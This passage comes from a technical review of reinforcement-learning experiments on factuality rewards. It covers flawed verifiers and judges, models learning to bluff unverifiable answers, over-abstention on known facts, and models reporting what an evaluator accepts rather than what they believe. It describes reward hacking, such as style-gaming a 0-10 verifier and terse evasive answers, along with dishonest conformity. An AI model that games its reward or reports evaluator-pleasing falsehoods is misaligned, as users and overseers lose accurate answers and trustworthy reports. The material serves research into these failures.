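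Runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, but Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 because the model's general abilities were declining. They don't mention a relevance bonus for the VeriScore baseline, although *Only Say What You Know*, which uses both rewards as baselines, includes one in its version. If the bonus was missing, the fall in the AlpacaEval win rate from 54.7% to 42.2% would be expected from the experiments of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

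Two further variants test parts of the design. One turns VeriScore into a binary reward by giving 1 to any response that scores above 0.5. The trained model still lost answer quality, so a binary score isn't enough. However, this threshold is much looser than Binary RAR, since a response can pass with several errors. The other variant keeps Binary RAR's check of the whole response but has the verifier rate it from 0 to 10. The model then exploited this rating by writing in styles that the verifier rated higher.

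Binary RAR can go wrong too. With a drift penalty of β = 0.001, one model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contain anything to contradict. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. (The smaller model was presumably the one affected, since the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001.)

The 2026 abstract by Chen, Asai and colleagues adds the theoretical result that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from the earlier formula for the optimum under a drift penalty, in which responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to one another. But "error-free" here means that the verifier found no error. Error-free responses therefore include a biography with an invented school that no page mentions, but exclude one with a true date that a faulty page contradicts.

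### The conflict-only test

Conflict-only VeriScore comes closest to isolating the effect of rewarding unverifiable claims. Like VeriScore, it splits the response into claims, searches for evidence on each one and gives a graded score. The only difference is that it counts an unverifiable claim in the response's favor.

Chen, Asai and colleagues point out that under this rule, all responses get the same reward if every retrieved document is irrelevant, so a failed search can't make the model less likely to state a true claim. Their claim-checking prompt labels a claim inconclusive when sources disagree about it, so the rule also helps with true claims that are disputed. These get full credit under the conflict-only reward and none under ordinary VeriScore.

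In training, however, the model learned to produce statements that were factually correct but less relevant, and its AlpacaEval performance fell. This failure is different from inventing details that nobody can check. Training with ordinary VeriScore also led to irrelevant facts, along with superficial, trivially true statements. The drift therefore probably comes mainly from basing the reward on a share of claims, which encourages padding under either rule. Rewarding unverifiable claims may make it worse, because the model can then earn reward for padding that no page supports.

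The test provides little evidence about what happens to unverifiable true claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues judged the variant by its hallucination rate and answer quality, and neither measure shows how many unverifiable claims the model made or how many of those were true.

### When a model learns to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the clearest evidence against rewarding answers that a checker can't confirm, but its experiments use logic, code and school mathematics, not fact checking.

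In the code task, a model sees a Python function and its specification. It answers either BUGGY, with a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), or CORRECT. Running the function can confirm a counterexample, but testing cannot prove that the function is correct. The reward is $r$ for a valid counterexample, 0 for an invalid one, and $b$ for CORRECT, which is not checked. CORRECT is an unverifiable true claim if the function works and a bluff if it has a bug.

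The main experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. The model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. To imitate the code task, Bottman and Oblomkov give a reward of $b$ for the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. The answer "underivable" gets a reward of $r$ only if the model also lists everything that can be derived and a checker accepts the list.

Consider a problem on which the bluff is false. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt passes the check. In a group of $n$ answers with $k$ bluffs, the expected advantages, without division by the standard deviation, are

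$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Training favors honest attempts if their average reward, $pr$, is greater than the reward for a bluff, $b$, and favors bluffs if it is smaller. With $p = 0.77$, $r = 0.621$ and $b = 0.6$, an honest attempt gets 0.48 on average and a bluff always gets 0.6, so training favors bluffs.

The experiment compared the checker with a "lottery" that rewards honest answers at random, at the rate the untrained model's attempts would have passed. The two rewards have the same average at the start, but the lottery's does not rise as the attempts improve. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered "underivable" at the end of training on the easier of two Datalog tasks.

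| $pr/b$ at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Well below the threshold, the model stopped giving the honest answer, which it had given about 99% of the time before this training. Just below the threshold, the checker could still preserve the honest answer. In the runs that started at 0.95, the model's honest attempts became valid more often, and $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. This raised the ratio above 1 before bluffs had replaced the honest attempts. In seven conditions covering the three kinds of task, no run that started above 1 collapsed.

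Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test whether the model could still tell derivable problems from underivable ones. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one problem of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, so the collapsed models still represented the difference even though their answers no longer reflected it. However, their activations had shifted, and the probe labelled 55–98% of underivable problems as derivable when it used its original cutoff.

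### Rewarding a true answer can encourage a false one

The code experiments also show how the treatment of unverifiable true claims affects false ones. Half of the programs are correct, and rewarding the model for answering CORRECT on those makes it more likely to give the same answer for buggy programs. Even at a ratio of 1.25, where honest attempts earn more than bluffs, one code model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0%, then recovered to 39% by the end of the run.

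In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training. At step 10, the model detected 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But by step 30 it also labeled every correct program buggy, whereas before training it had labeled 80% of them correct.

A high reward for the checkable answer had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. The reward never favored BUGGY on those programs, since no counterexample to them exists, but the models carried over the habit of answering BUGGY from the programs that did have bugs. So a reward can make a model give a true but unverifiable answer less often without penalizing that answer, if the reward for a checkable answer on similar questions is high enough.

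### From bluffing to factual claims

A contradiction-only reward gives supported and unverifiable claims the same reward, so $r = b$ and the ratio $pr/b$ equals $p$, which is below 1 for any checkable claim that might be contradicted. A model should therefore learn to prefer vague or obscure statements that no page addresses. The biographies written after Binary RAR training don't show this preference, since their unsupported claims fell by three-quarters.

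Several differences could explain the result. The Datalog model has to choose one of two answers, but the biography model can get full reward by making fewer claims. The biography model also can't predict which claims the verifier will fail to find, whereas answering "derivable" is always safe. Finally, Chen, Asai and colleagues removed training questions with fewer than three retrieved documents, so uncheckable subjects were rarer. A model that could predict the gaps in the search, perhaps by searching for itself, would be in a position more like the Datalog model's.

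The models in the bluffing experiments had at most 3.8 billion parameters, many conditions had a single run, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded false answers. The experiments show that this incentive can override a model's knowledge, but not how often it would do so in fact-checking.

A support-required reward discourages invented claims that no page mentions, but it also encourages the model to replace obscure true details with familiar facts. A contradiction-only reward lets the model keep those details, along with any inventions that the search can't catch. Neither reward protects a true claim that the verifier contradicts, and Binary RAR creates the strongest incentive to drop such a claim.

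Unverifiable answers could also get an intermediate reward. Suppose a supported answer to a short question earns 1, a contradicted one earns 0, "I don't know" earns 0.5 and an unverifiable answer earns $b$. A true answer that the verifier can't settle earns more than abstaining only if $b$ is above 0.5. To keep the model from preferring an uncheckable answer to a checkable one with an 80% chance of support and a 20% chance of contradiction, $b$ must be below 0.8. A value of 0.65 meets both conditions. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would lower the threshold for one of their models to $r = b$, in which case even a slightly higher reward for checkable answers might be enough.

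The order of training also mattered. On the harder Datalog task, a model first trained with no reward for unproved answers stayed at least 67% honest when that reward was introduced. Models that received the same reward from the start ended up 20–47% honest. A fact-checking version would reward only supported claims at first and add a reward for unverifiable ones later, but nobody has tested it.

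At $b = 0.65$, though, an invented answer that no page addresses also gets a higher reward than "I don't know". Whether rewarding unverifiable claims does more good than harm depends on how many of the model's unverifiable claims are true, which neither fact-checking experiment measured.

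## Correct answers rejected in training: refusal without forgetting

In a long answer, it is hard to trace what happens to a true claim that the verifier didn't credit, because nobody knows which claims the model would otherwise have made. Short questions make this easier, because researchers can record the model's answer before training, have a grader reject it, and ask the same kind of question again afterward. Yue and Vance did this in 814 training runs. The models' answers were a few words long, so the results don't come from claim-level fact checking.

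The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the reward described earlier, in which "I don't know" earns half as much as an accepted answer. Each run trained a model on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included answer keys, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that could see the reference answer, and artificial graders with errors placed by hand. An answer counted as right if the answer key or an audit by Sonnet accepted it. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items they could settle.

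### Twelve training answers

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At the strict setting, where a judge accepts only 35% of the untrained model's answers, the Qwen3.5 judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers.

Yue and Vance tested how this affected other questions by asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them in the training data. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After 120 training steps, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the 65. It still named Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan but declined to name the capitals of Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, which it had given correctly in all 32 samples before training.

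The other judges had much the same effect on Llama.

| Judge at the strict setting | Training answers rejected (of 12) | Accepts Llama's right answers: former states | Accepts Llama's right answers: present-day states | Trained Llama abstains: former states | Trained Llama abstains: present-day states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 11 | 13% | 86% | 98% | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 10 | 14% | 91% | 94% | 6% |
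| Gemma 4 | 8 | 37% | 88% | 91% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 | 9 | 16% | 54% | 89% | 5% |

The trained Qwen models abstained on 53–82% of the former-state capitals they had known.

Llama came close to following a rule of answering questions about present-day states and abstaining on former ones, although the judge's scores for the two groups differed only in degree. The OLMo judge would reject 46% of Llama's correct answers about present-day states, yet Llama abstained on only 5% of them. Llama also abstained on 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

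The models may have learned to decline to name the capital of anything other than a familiar country, not just of former states. In an earlier test on little-known places that still exist, models trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge abstained on 61% (Qwen) and 80% (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

### Changing only the verdicts

Something other than the rejections could explain the later abstention. For example, the model might have been less sure of all these capitals from the start. Yue and Vance therefore replaced the Mistral judge with a grader that copied its rejections on the training questions, and set the grader's verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand. They trained two models of each kind per setting. The table shows how often the models abstained on unseen former-state capitals they had known, with the results of the two runs in brackets.

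| Training answers rejected (of 12) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% (9, 54) | 15% (12, 17) |
| 4 | 85% (79, 91) | 41% (34, 48) |
| 8 | 91% (89, 93) | 81% (78, 83) |
| 12 | 97% (95, 98) | 76% (67, 85) |

Overall abstention stayed at 62–71% in all these settings, and the models still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals. Four rejected answers out of 750 training questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in the category.

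The 31% in Llama's first row shows that a strict grader has some effect even when it accepts all twelve answers. A second version of the test used a much more lenient grader, which copied the Qwen3.5 judge at a setting where the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Three Llama runs abstained on an average of 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and the average was 90% when all twelve were rejected. Overall abstention was only 8% and 6%, respectively.

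Three further controls separate the effect of strictness from the effect of which answers are rejected:

- An answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall abstention as the strict judges, cost Qwen 19% of the former-state capitals and Llama 50%.
- A grader that rejected as many questions as the Mistral judge, but chose them arbitrarily, rejected seven or eight of the twelve and at least half of the other known capitals in training. In the three Llama runs that didn't collapse into near-total abstention, the model then abstained on 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones, so it no longer separated the two.
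- A grader that rejected whole types of question, but none about capitals, produced models that abstained on 66–72% of questions overall and on at most 2% of the former-state capitals.

A model learns to abstain from one category of questions when the grader rejects correct answers in that category during training but accepts them for similar questions outside it. It also abstains more when the grader rejects a larger share of those answers. Abstention on new questions of one type rose by 39 percentage points when the grader rejected 80% of correct answers to that type, and by 10 points when it rejected half.

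### What accuracy and juries miss

Ordinary measurements may not reveal the loss. Llama models trained with the Qwen3.5 and Mistral judges at the lenient setting that matched the answer key gave about a third as many wrong answers as those trained with the same judges at their default setting. The lenient-setting models earned 81 and 82 points out of 100 when the training reward was computed from the true answers, compared with 82 at the default. But they abstained on an average of 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals they had known, while models trained with equally strict random rejections abstained on only 4–5%. With the judges, the rate varied widely between runs, from 10% to 68% for one and from 24% to 67% for the other.

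At the strict setting, too, the judges mostly changed which questions the models declined. Across all test questions, models trained with judges withheld an average of 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate.

Yue and Vance found a second lost category by counting which kinds of correct training answers the judges rejected most, among them answers to "In what country is X?" They then tested the trained models on 2,569 new PopQA questions. Llama models trained with strict judges abstained on 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered correctly almost every time, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. On genre and occupation questions, random rejections did more damage than the judges.

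Researchers could use this count as a warning before training, and they wouldn't need an answer key if they applied it to answers the model gives consistently. But it is an imprecise predictor. At the strict setting, its ranking of question types roughly matched the order in which Llama later stopped answering them (a rank correlation of 0.65), while at the lenient setting it had almost no predictive value (0.14).

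Using several judges didn't help. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of all five judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. But when Yue and Vance made the vote strict enough to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the trained Qwen model abstained on 85% of the former-state capitals and the Llama model on 95%. A looser vote would have rejected two to four of the twelve, but they didn't train a model with it.

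### Blocking "I don't know"

A model that stops giving an answer may have forgotten it or may only have stopped saying it. Forcing it to answer can distinguish the two. When a trained model abstained, Yue and Vance blocked the first word or word fragment of the refusal and generated the reply again. If the model declined another way, they blocked that too, for up to five rounds. They didn't change the model's weights.

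When forced to answer, Llama models trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states on which they had abstained. Across all four strict judges, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen, and the answer was usually the same one the model had given before training. Some of the remaining errors were close to correct. For the Ottoman capital, four of six Llama runs gave Edirne, an earlier capital, and the other two gave Constantinople.

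The test covers only capitals that the untrained model had answered correctly, so accuracy could hardly have improved, and a small drop might be ordinary drift. When models were forced to answer all test questions, those trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge scored 1.8 points below the untrained ones. Training with this judge therefore made the models slightly less accurate and much less likely to answer.

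Che and colleagues provide independent evidence that a model can decline questions it still knows how to answer. Their small model also kept its accuracy when forced to answer, although the penalty for errors, rather than false rejections, caused its abstention. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the typical probability of answering fell to about 0.01%, stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps, and recovered to 100% by step 7,900, although the model still declined some questions. A model can therefore resume answering if training continues long enough, but the smaller model hadn't recovered after 8,000 steps.

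If a model gives an answer only when forced to, its users still don't get that answer. The difference between refusing and forgetting matters mainly for repair. Getting the model to answer again should be easier than reteaching the facts, though Yue and Vance didn't try to retrain the models that had lost a category.

### Wrong answers that a grader accepted

Accepting wrong answers in training mostly affected only the questions on which it happened. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. An artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers showed the same pattern. It accepted 83–85% of its model's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

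Memorizing an accepted wrong answer also depended on repetition. The effect appeared when the model saw the question a second time and had roughly doubled by the fifth. By contrast, a strict judge's rejections had about as large an effect when the model saw 3,840 questions once each as when it saw 750 questions about five times each.

Whether the effects of a checker's errors spread to new questions depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can detect in the question or in the form of its own answer. Yue and Vance also tested the explanation that false rejections spread and false acceptances don't, and it failed. The table gives the effect on new questions as a share of the effect on training questions.

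| Grader's error | Share carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects a random half of every type of question | 4% |
| Rejects what a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers that all judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

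A model can learn to write longer answers or to avoid questions about former states, because it can recognize both patterns when it answers a new question, but it can't generalize from an arbitrary mistake about one person's birthplace to the next person.

### When rejections fall on every kind of question

The answer key for NQ-open rejected correct answers less selectively. As mentioned earlier, it rejected more than a third of them, and these were spread over all kinds of question. The keys for the other two collections rejected only 4–13%. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored 59.8 points out of 100, slightly below its score of 61.1 before training. Four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to every question.

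In those four runs, forcing the models to answer didn't recover the knowledge. They were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Part of the gap arose because 45% of attempts produced no answer even after five rounds of blocking. But the models had also lost accuracy, since they were right on only about 8% of the questions they did answer. This loss seems to accompany complete collapse, whatever causes the collapse. One Qwen run whose judge could see the reference answers collapsed in the same way and was right on 9% of questions when forced.

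TruthRL contains a second example of widespread abstention. In the run described earlier, where a rule-based grader replaced the language model, the trained model declined almost every question. Wei and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 49% of the questions correctly from retrieved web pages before training.

The first version of the paper explains that the rule-based grader used string matching and that correct answers rarely matched the reference text exactly. For example, one reference is a full sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, though she has been nominated twice. A model that answers "0" is right, but string matching would reject its answer.

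This is the same over-abstention that Yue and Vance saw on NQ-open. The comparison changes only the grader, so false rejections are the likely cause. But Wei and colleagues didn't force the trained model to answer, so we can't tell from their result whether the model still had the knowledge.

A model can learn to abstain generally even without false rejections. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a checker that compared numbers, a reward of 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, the model abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Widespread abstention alone is therefore weak evidence that a checker has been rejecting correct answers.

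False rejections had this effect because the models could earn more reward by declining to answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that if a verifier rejects everything from one domain, training in that domain can only plateau, because the verifier provides no useful signal there. In the same study, a verifier that rejected correct answers written in English taught a Qwen model to answer in Chinese. Training moved that model toward the reply that still earned credit, just as it moved Yue and Vance's models toward "I don't know".

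### What the judge's knowledge adds

In Yue and Vance's experiments, the graders' knowledge led to only about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions, even though a judge's errors about a category can spread. They compared each trained model with a simple baseline that sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and abstained where the samples agreed least, as often as the trained model abstained. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

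The models could therefore largely be graded against their own answers. In another set of runs, the reward accepted any answer that appeared in at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples. If no answer did, only "I don't know" was rewarded. This method used no judge or answer key, yet on average it came within 0.2 points of training with the key. The models abstained on 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they could name before training. On TriviaQA, Qwen fell 3.4 points short because it often repeated the same wrong answer. Fixing this required a stricter majority, and researchers need some labelled questions to choose one.

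Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They compared TruthRL with an untrained model whose answers they discarded when its samples disagreed in meaning. When both methods withheld the same number of answers, about 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with about 85% for the simpler method.

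But they found that TruthRL also corrected some answers, for a net gain equal to about 5% of the questions answered. That is well above the 1% that Yue and Vance attribute to a grader's knowledge. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the drift penalty probably matters too. Yue and Vance set it to 0.2, while Wei and colleagues used 0.001 in their own TruthRL runs, which leaves the model much freer to change its answers.

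Zhang and colleagues propose training a model only to answer correctly, then using a separate confidence estimate to decide when it should abstain. Across their comparisons, this gave an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same number of answers. It also removes the reward for "I don't know", so wrongly rejecting a correct answer would not reinforce that reply. The confidence estimate could still be too low for correct answers if researchers fitted it to verdicts from the same faulty verifier.

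### Closer to "not confirmed" than to "contradicted"

The judges in the main experiments read no documents, so no page contradicted the correct answers they rejected. The judges usually would not have given a different answer themselves, either. Yue and Vance asked the Qwen3.5 judge the TriviaQA questions directly. Of the correct answers it had rejected at the strict setting, it gave the right answer itself for 81% of those from the Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama.

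Many of these rejections follow from the setting alone. If a share $\rho$ of the model's answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{A}{\rho}\right)$$

of the right ones, however much it knows. About 83% of the untrained Llama's sampled answers to the PopQA training questions were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of them has to reject at least 58% of the right ones. Its knowledge can only affect which ones it rejects. Even a judge that could see the reference answer wasn't safe. At its default setting it cost the models none of the former-state capitals, but when Yue and Vance tightened it to 35%, Llama abstained on roughly 73% of them.

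Instead of making a lenient judge stricter, one can raise the reward for "I don't know". With that reward raised to 0.85 and advantages not divided by the standard deviation, Llama kept 99% of the former-state capitals under the Qwen3.5 judge. But it answered 26% of the PopQA test questions wrongly, compared with 16% when an answer key replaced the judge.

The rewards also make these rejections more like "unverifiable" verdicts than "contradicted" ones. At the strict setting, the judges accepted only 1–3% of wrong PopQA answers, so switching to a rival answer would rarely have been rewarded. Only "I don't know" reliably earned a higher reward than the rejected true answer.

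The models shifted toward abstention, as expected from those payoffs, but much further than the earlier calculation suggested. With the same drift penalty of 0.2, that calculation gave a 27% chance of "I don't know" for a true answer that the model had originally given 90% of the time, but Llama abstained on 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains part of the gap, since it enlarges small differences in reward. The calculation also treated each question separately, while in these runs a dozen verdicts affected a whole category.

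A document that contradicted the same eleven answers would have left their reward at 0, so it could have changed the outcome only by supporting another answer that the model sometimes gave. Only the lenient version of the twelve-verdict test resembles this case, because its grader accepted 38% of wrong answers at random. Llama still abstained on 90% of the unseen capitals when the grader rejected the twelve. This fits the expectation that a model rarely abandons a fact it knows well, but accepting wrong answers at random is not much like a page that supports the same false answer every time.

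The result is a concern for factuality training because failed searches also follow patterns. In the LLMpedia counts, for example, unverifiable claims increase for obscure subjects. If a support-required reward also gave credit for abstaining, a model could learn to decline questions about minor historical figures in general, including questions it could answer. Nobody has run that experiment with a verifier that searches for documents.

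### How far the result extends

The drift penalty probably explains much of why knowledge survived. Training changed 8–17% of the models' answers to new questions with the penalty, compared with 22–94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 75% to 39% even when the models had to answer. Two Qwen runs without the penalty improved slightly, so the loss isn't inevitable. The main Binary RAR run used a penalty far smaller than 0.2, so results obtained at 0.2 may not hold there.

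The models were also small by current standards, and Yue and Vance trained only a small set of added weights. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, rejections spread less strongly to new questions. Both lost categories come from PopQA, where 142 of the 750 training questions asked for a capital, so the models had many similar examples to learn a boundary from.

Yue and Vance considered extending the work to open-ended requests. They had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, but the judges' rejections of harmless responses weren't concentrated in particular categories. That left no pattern for a model to learn, so they didn't train one.

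Long answers would also need a different test. A model trained on biographies can leave out a rejected kind of detail without saying "I don't know", so there is no refusal to block. Researchers would have to ask for the missing detail directly and compare the reply with the untrained model's.

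## When training teaches a false answer

The judges in the previous experiments rejected many true answers but seldom accepted false ones, so their models learned to say "I don't know". A verifier that relies on the page dating Mary I's accession to 1554 is worse, because it rejects the true year, 1553, and rewards 1554. A model that sometimes answers 1554 can then learn to give that answer regularly. Training may have changed its belief about the date, or may only have taught it which date earns the reward.

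### Truthfulness, honesty and conformity

An answer is truthful if it matches the world, honest if it matches what the model believes, and conforming if it matches what the verifier accepts, which here is 1554.

| Model believes | Model answers | Truthful | Honest | Conforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1553 | 1553 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1553 | 1554 | No | No | Yes |
| 1554 | 1554 | No | Yes | Yes |

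The verifier checks only the answer, so the answers in the last two rows get the same reward. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar distinction when testing models. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth. A belief here is a claim that the model uses consistently, both when asked about it directly and in related situations.

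*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training can favor conformity over honesty. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A part of the system called the reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and people label its answers for training. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which tells people what the system has worked out about the room, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers as long as people understand what they see, but they differ if a thief tampers with the camera after training has ended.

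Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator when the two would otherwise earn the same reward. If a person labels one scene wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and loses no reward, while the direct translator loses reward for being right. The page that gives 1554 leads to the same kind of mistake, made by the verifier instead of a person.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this argument. They call an answer honest if the model considers no other answer more probable. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training whose pattern the model can learn, any model capable enough to earn the highest possible reward in every situation is dishonest and reports what the evaluator would accept. Their result is weaker if the evaluator is perfect in training but would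 err elsewhere. In that case, training that doesn't favor one equally capable model over another may produce one that imitates the evaluator, but it doesn't have to.

The models in this report are far less capable than the theorems assume, and their training stops early. They could end up believing something false and reporting it honestly, as in the table's last row. The theorem about mistakes in training also requires the mistakes to follow a pattern. A model can't predict the verifier's mistakes about other monarchs from one bad page about Mary I.

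### Random errors shrink the signal

How much damage errors do also depends on whether they follow a pattern. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, as if the verifier reversed some of its verdicts at random. A systematic error depends on a feature of the question or response, so it happens again whenever that feature appears.

As before, $s_T$ and $s_F$ are the shares of true and false answers that the verifier accepts. One minus the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate is

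$$J = 1 - s_F - (1 - s_T) = s_T - s_F$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has $J = 0$. The earlier example verifier, which supports 68% of true claims and 10% of false ones, has $J = 0.58$.

With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is the average gap in reward between a true answer and a false one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the average reward as $s_F + J R^*$, where $R^*$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $s_F$. Random errors therefore weaken the signal but don't change its direction as long as $J$ is positive.

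Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the chance $p$ of a wrong answer changes during GRPO training on one prompt:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ sets the learning speed and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, however small, wrong answers die out. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly altered rewards, its accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

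Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerates many random errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems and reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. With correct rewards, the model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890. The score stayed within 0.01 of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and fell by 0.02 at 30%. These scores are uncertain enough that the true losses could be larger.

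Their noise was new on every visit to a problem, which makes it mostly harmless. If the chance of a reversal is 20% and training visits a question five times, the verdicts are wrong on most of those visits for only about 6% of questions. A bad page is wrong on all five. Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors can persist. With a judge of 30 billion parameters the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests, and with one of 4 billion it was 0.704. (Each judge had a single run.)

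### A reversed fact inside a good average

Suppose a verifier checks answers to 1,000 questions. It judges every answer correctly on 950 of them. On the other 50, it relies on an inaccurate page, so it rejects the true answer and accepts the false one that the model sometimes gives. Overall, it accepts 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones, which gives $J = 0.90$, an excellent score by the usual standard.

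But the equation, like GRPO's comparison of answers, applies to one question at a time. On the 50 bad questions, the verifier accepts all the false answers and none of the true ones, so $J = -1$. The training signal is as strong as with a perfect verifier, but it pushes the model toward false answers. The 950 good questions can offset this only through whatever the model generalizes from them.

| Verifier on one question | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | $J$ |
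|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good page | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Finds nothing, support-required reward | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Finds nothing, contradiction-only reward | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Contradicts the truth, supports a rival that the model never gives | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Contradicts the truth, supports a quarter of the model's false answers | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Contradicts the truth, supports all of the model's false answers | 0% | 100% | −1 |

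A true claim can lose its training signal when the fact checker cannot confirm it. The signal can reverse only if the checker contradicts the claim and the model also produces a false answer that the checker rewards. The reversal then reinforces itself, because training makes the rewarded answer more common among the model's false answers, which moves $J$ from −0.25 toward −1.

When $J = -1$, $\sigma(p)$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so under this equation the chance of a false answer grows at a rate of $\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. Growth is about 17 times slower when the rival starts at 4% than when it starts at 50%, and about 4,000 times slower when it starts at 0.1%. This is another reason why well-known facts are safer, even when the signal is fully reversed. The calculation leaves out the drift penalty and the "I don't know" answer, which could draw the model away from both dates.

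The corrections for noisy rewards that Cai and colleagues propose don't help here. One replaces the observed reward $\tilde{R}$ with $(\tilde{R} - s_F)/J$. With the averages above, an accepted answer gets 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.06. On a question with a bad page, the false answer, 1554, is accepted and 1553 is rejected, so the correction slightly widens the gap in favor of the false answer. The method assumes the same error rates for every question. Cai and colleagues note that when the rates vary, it corrects only for the average and some bias remains.

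### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of rewarding a model for its own errors in mathematics. They started with an earlier dataset that used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels. All the labels were supposed to be wrong, but 8 of the first 20 they checked were right. An incomplete answer key or a weak equivalence check had rejected these correct answers. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with labels that really were wrong, and trained the same model on them with GRPO.

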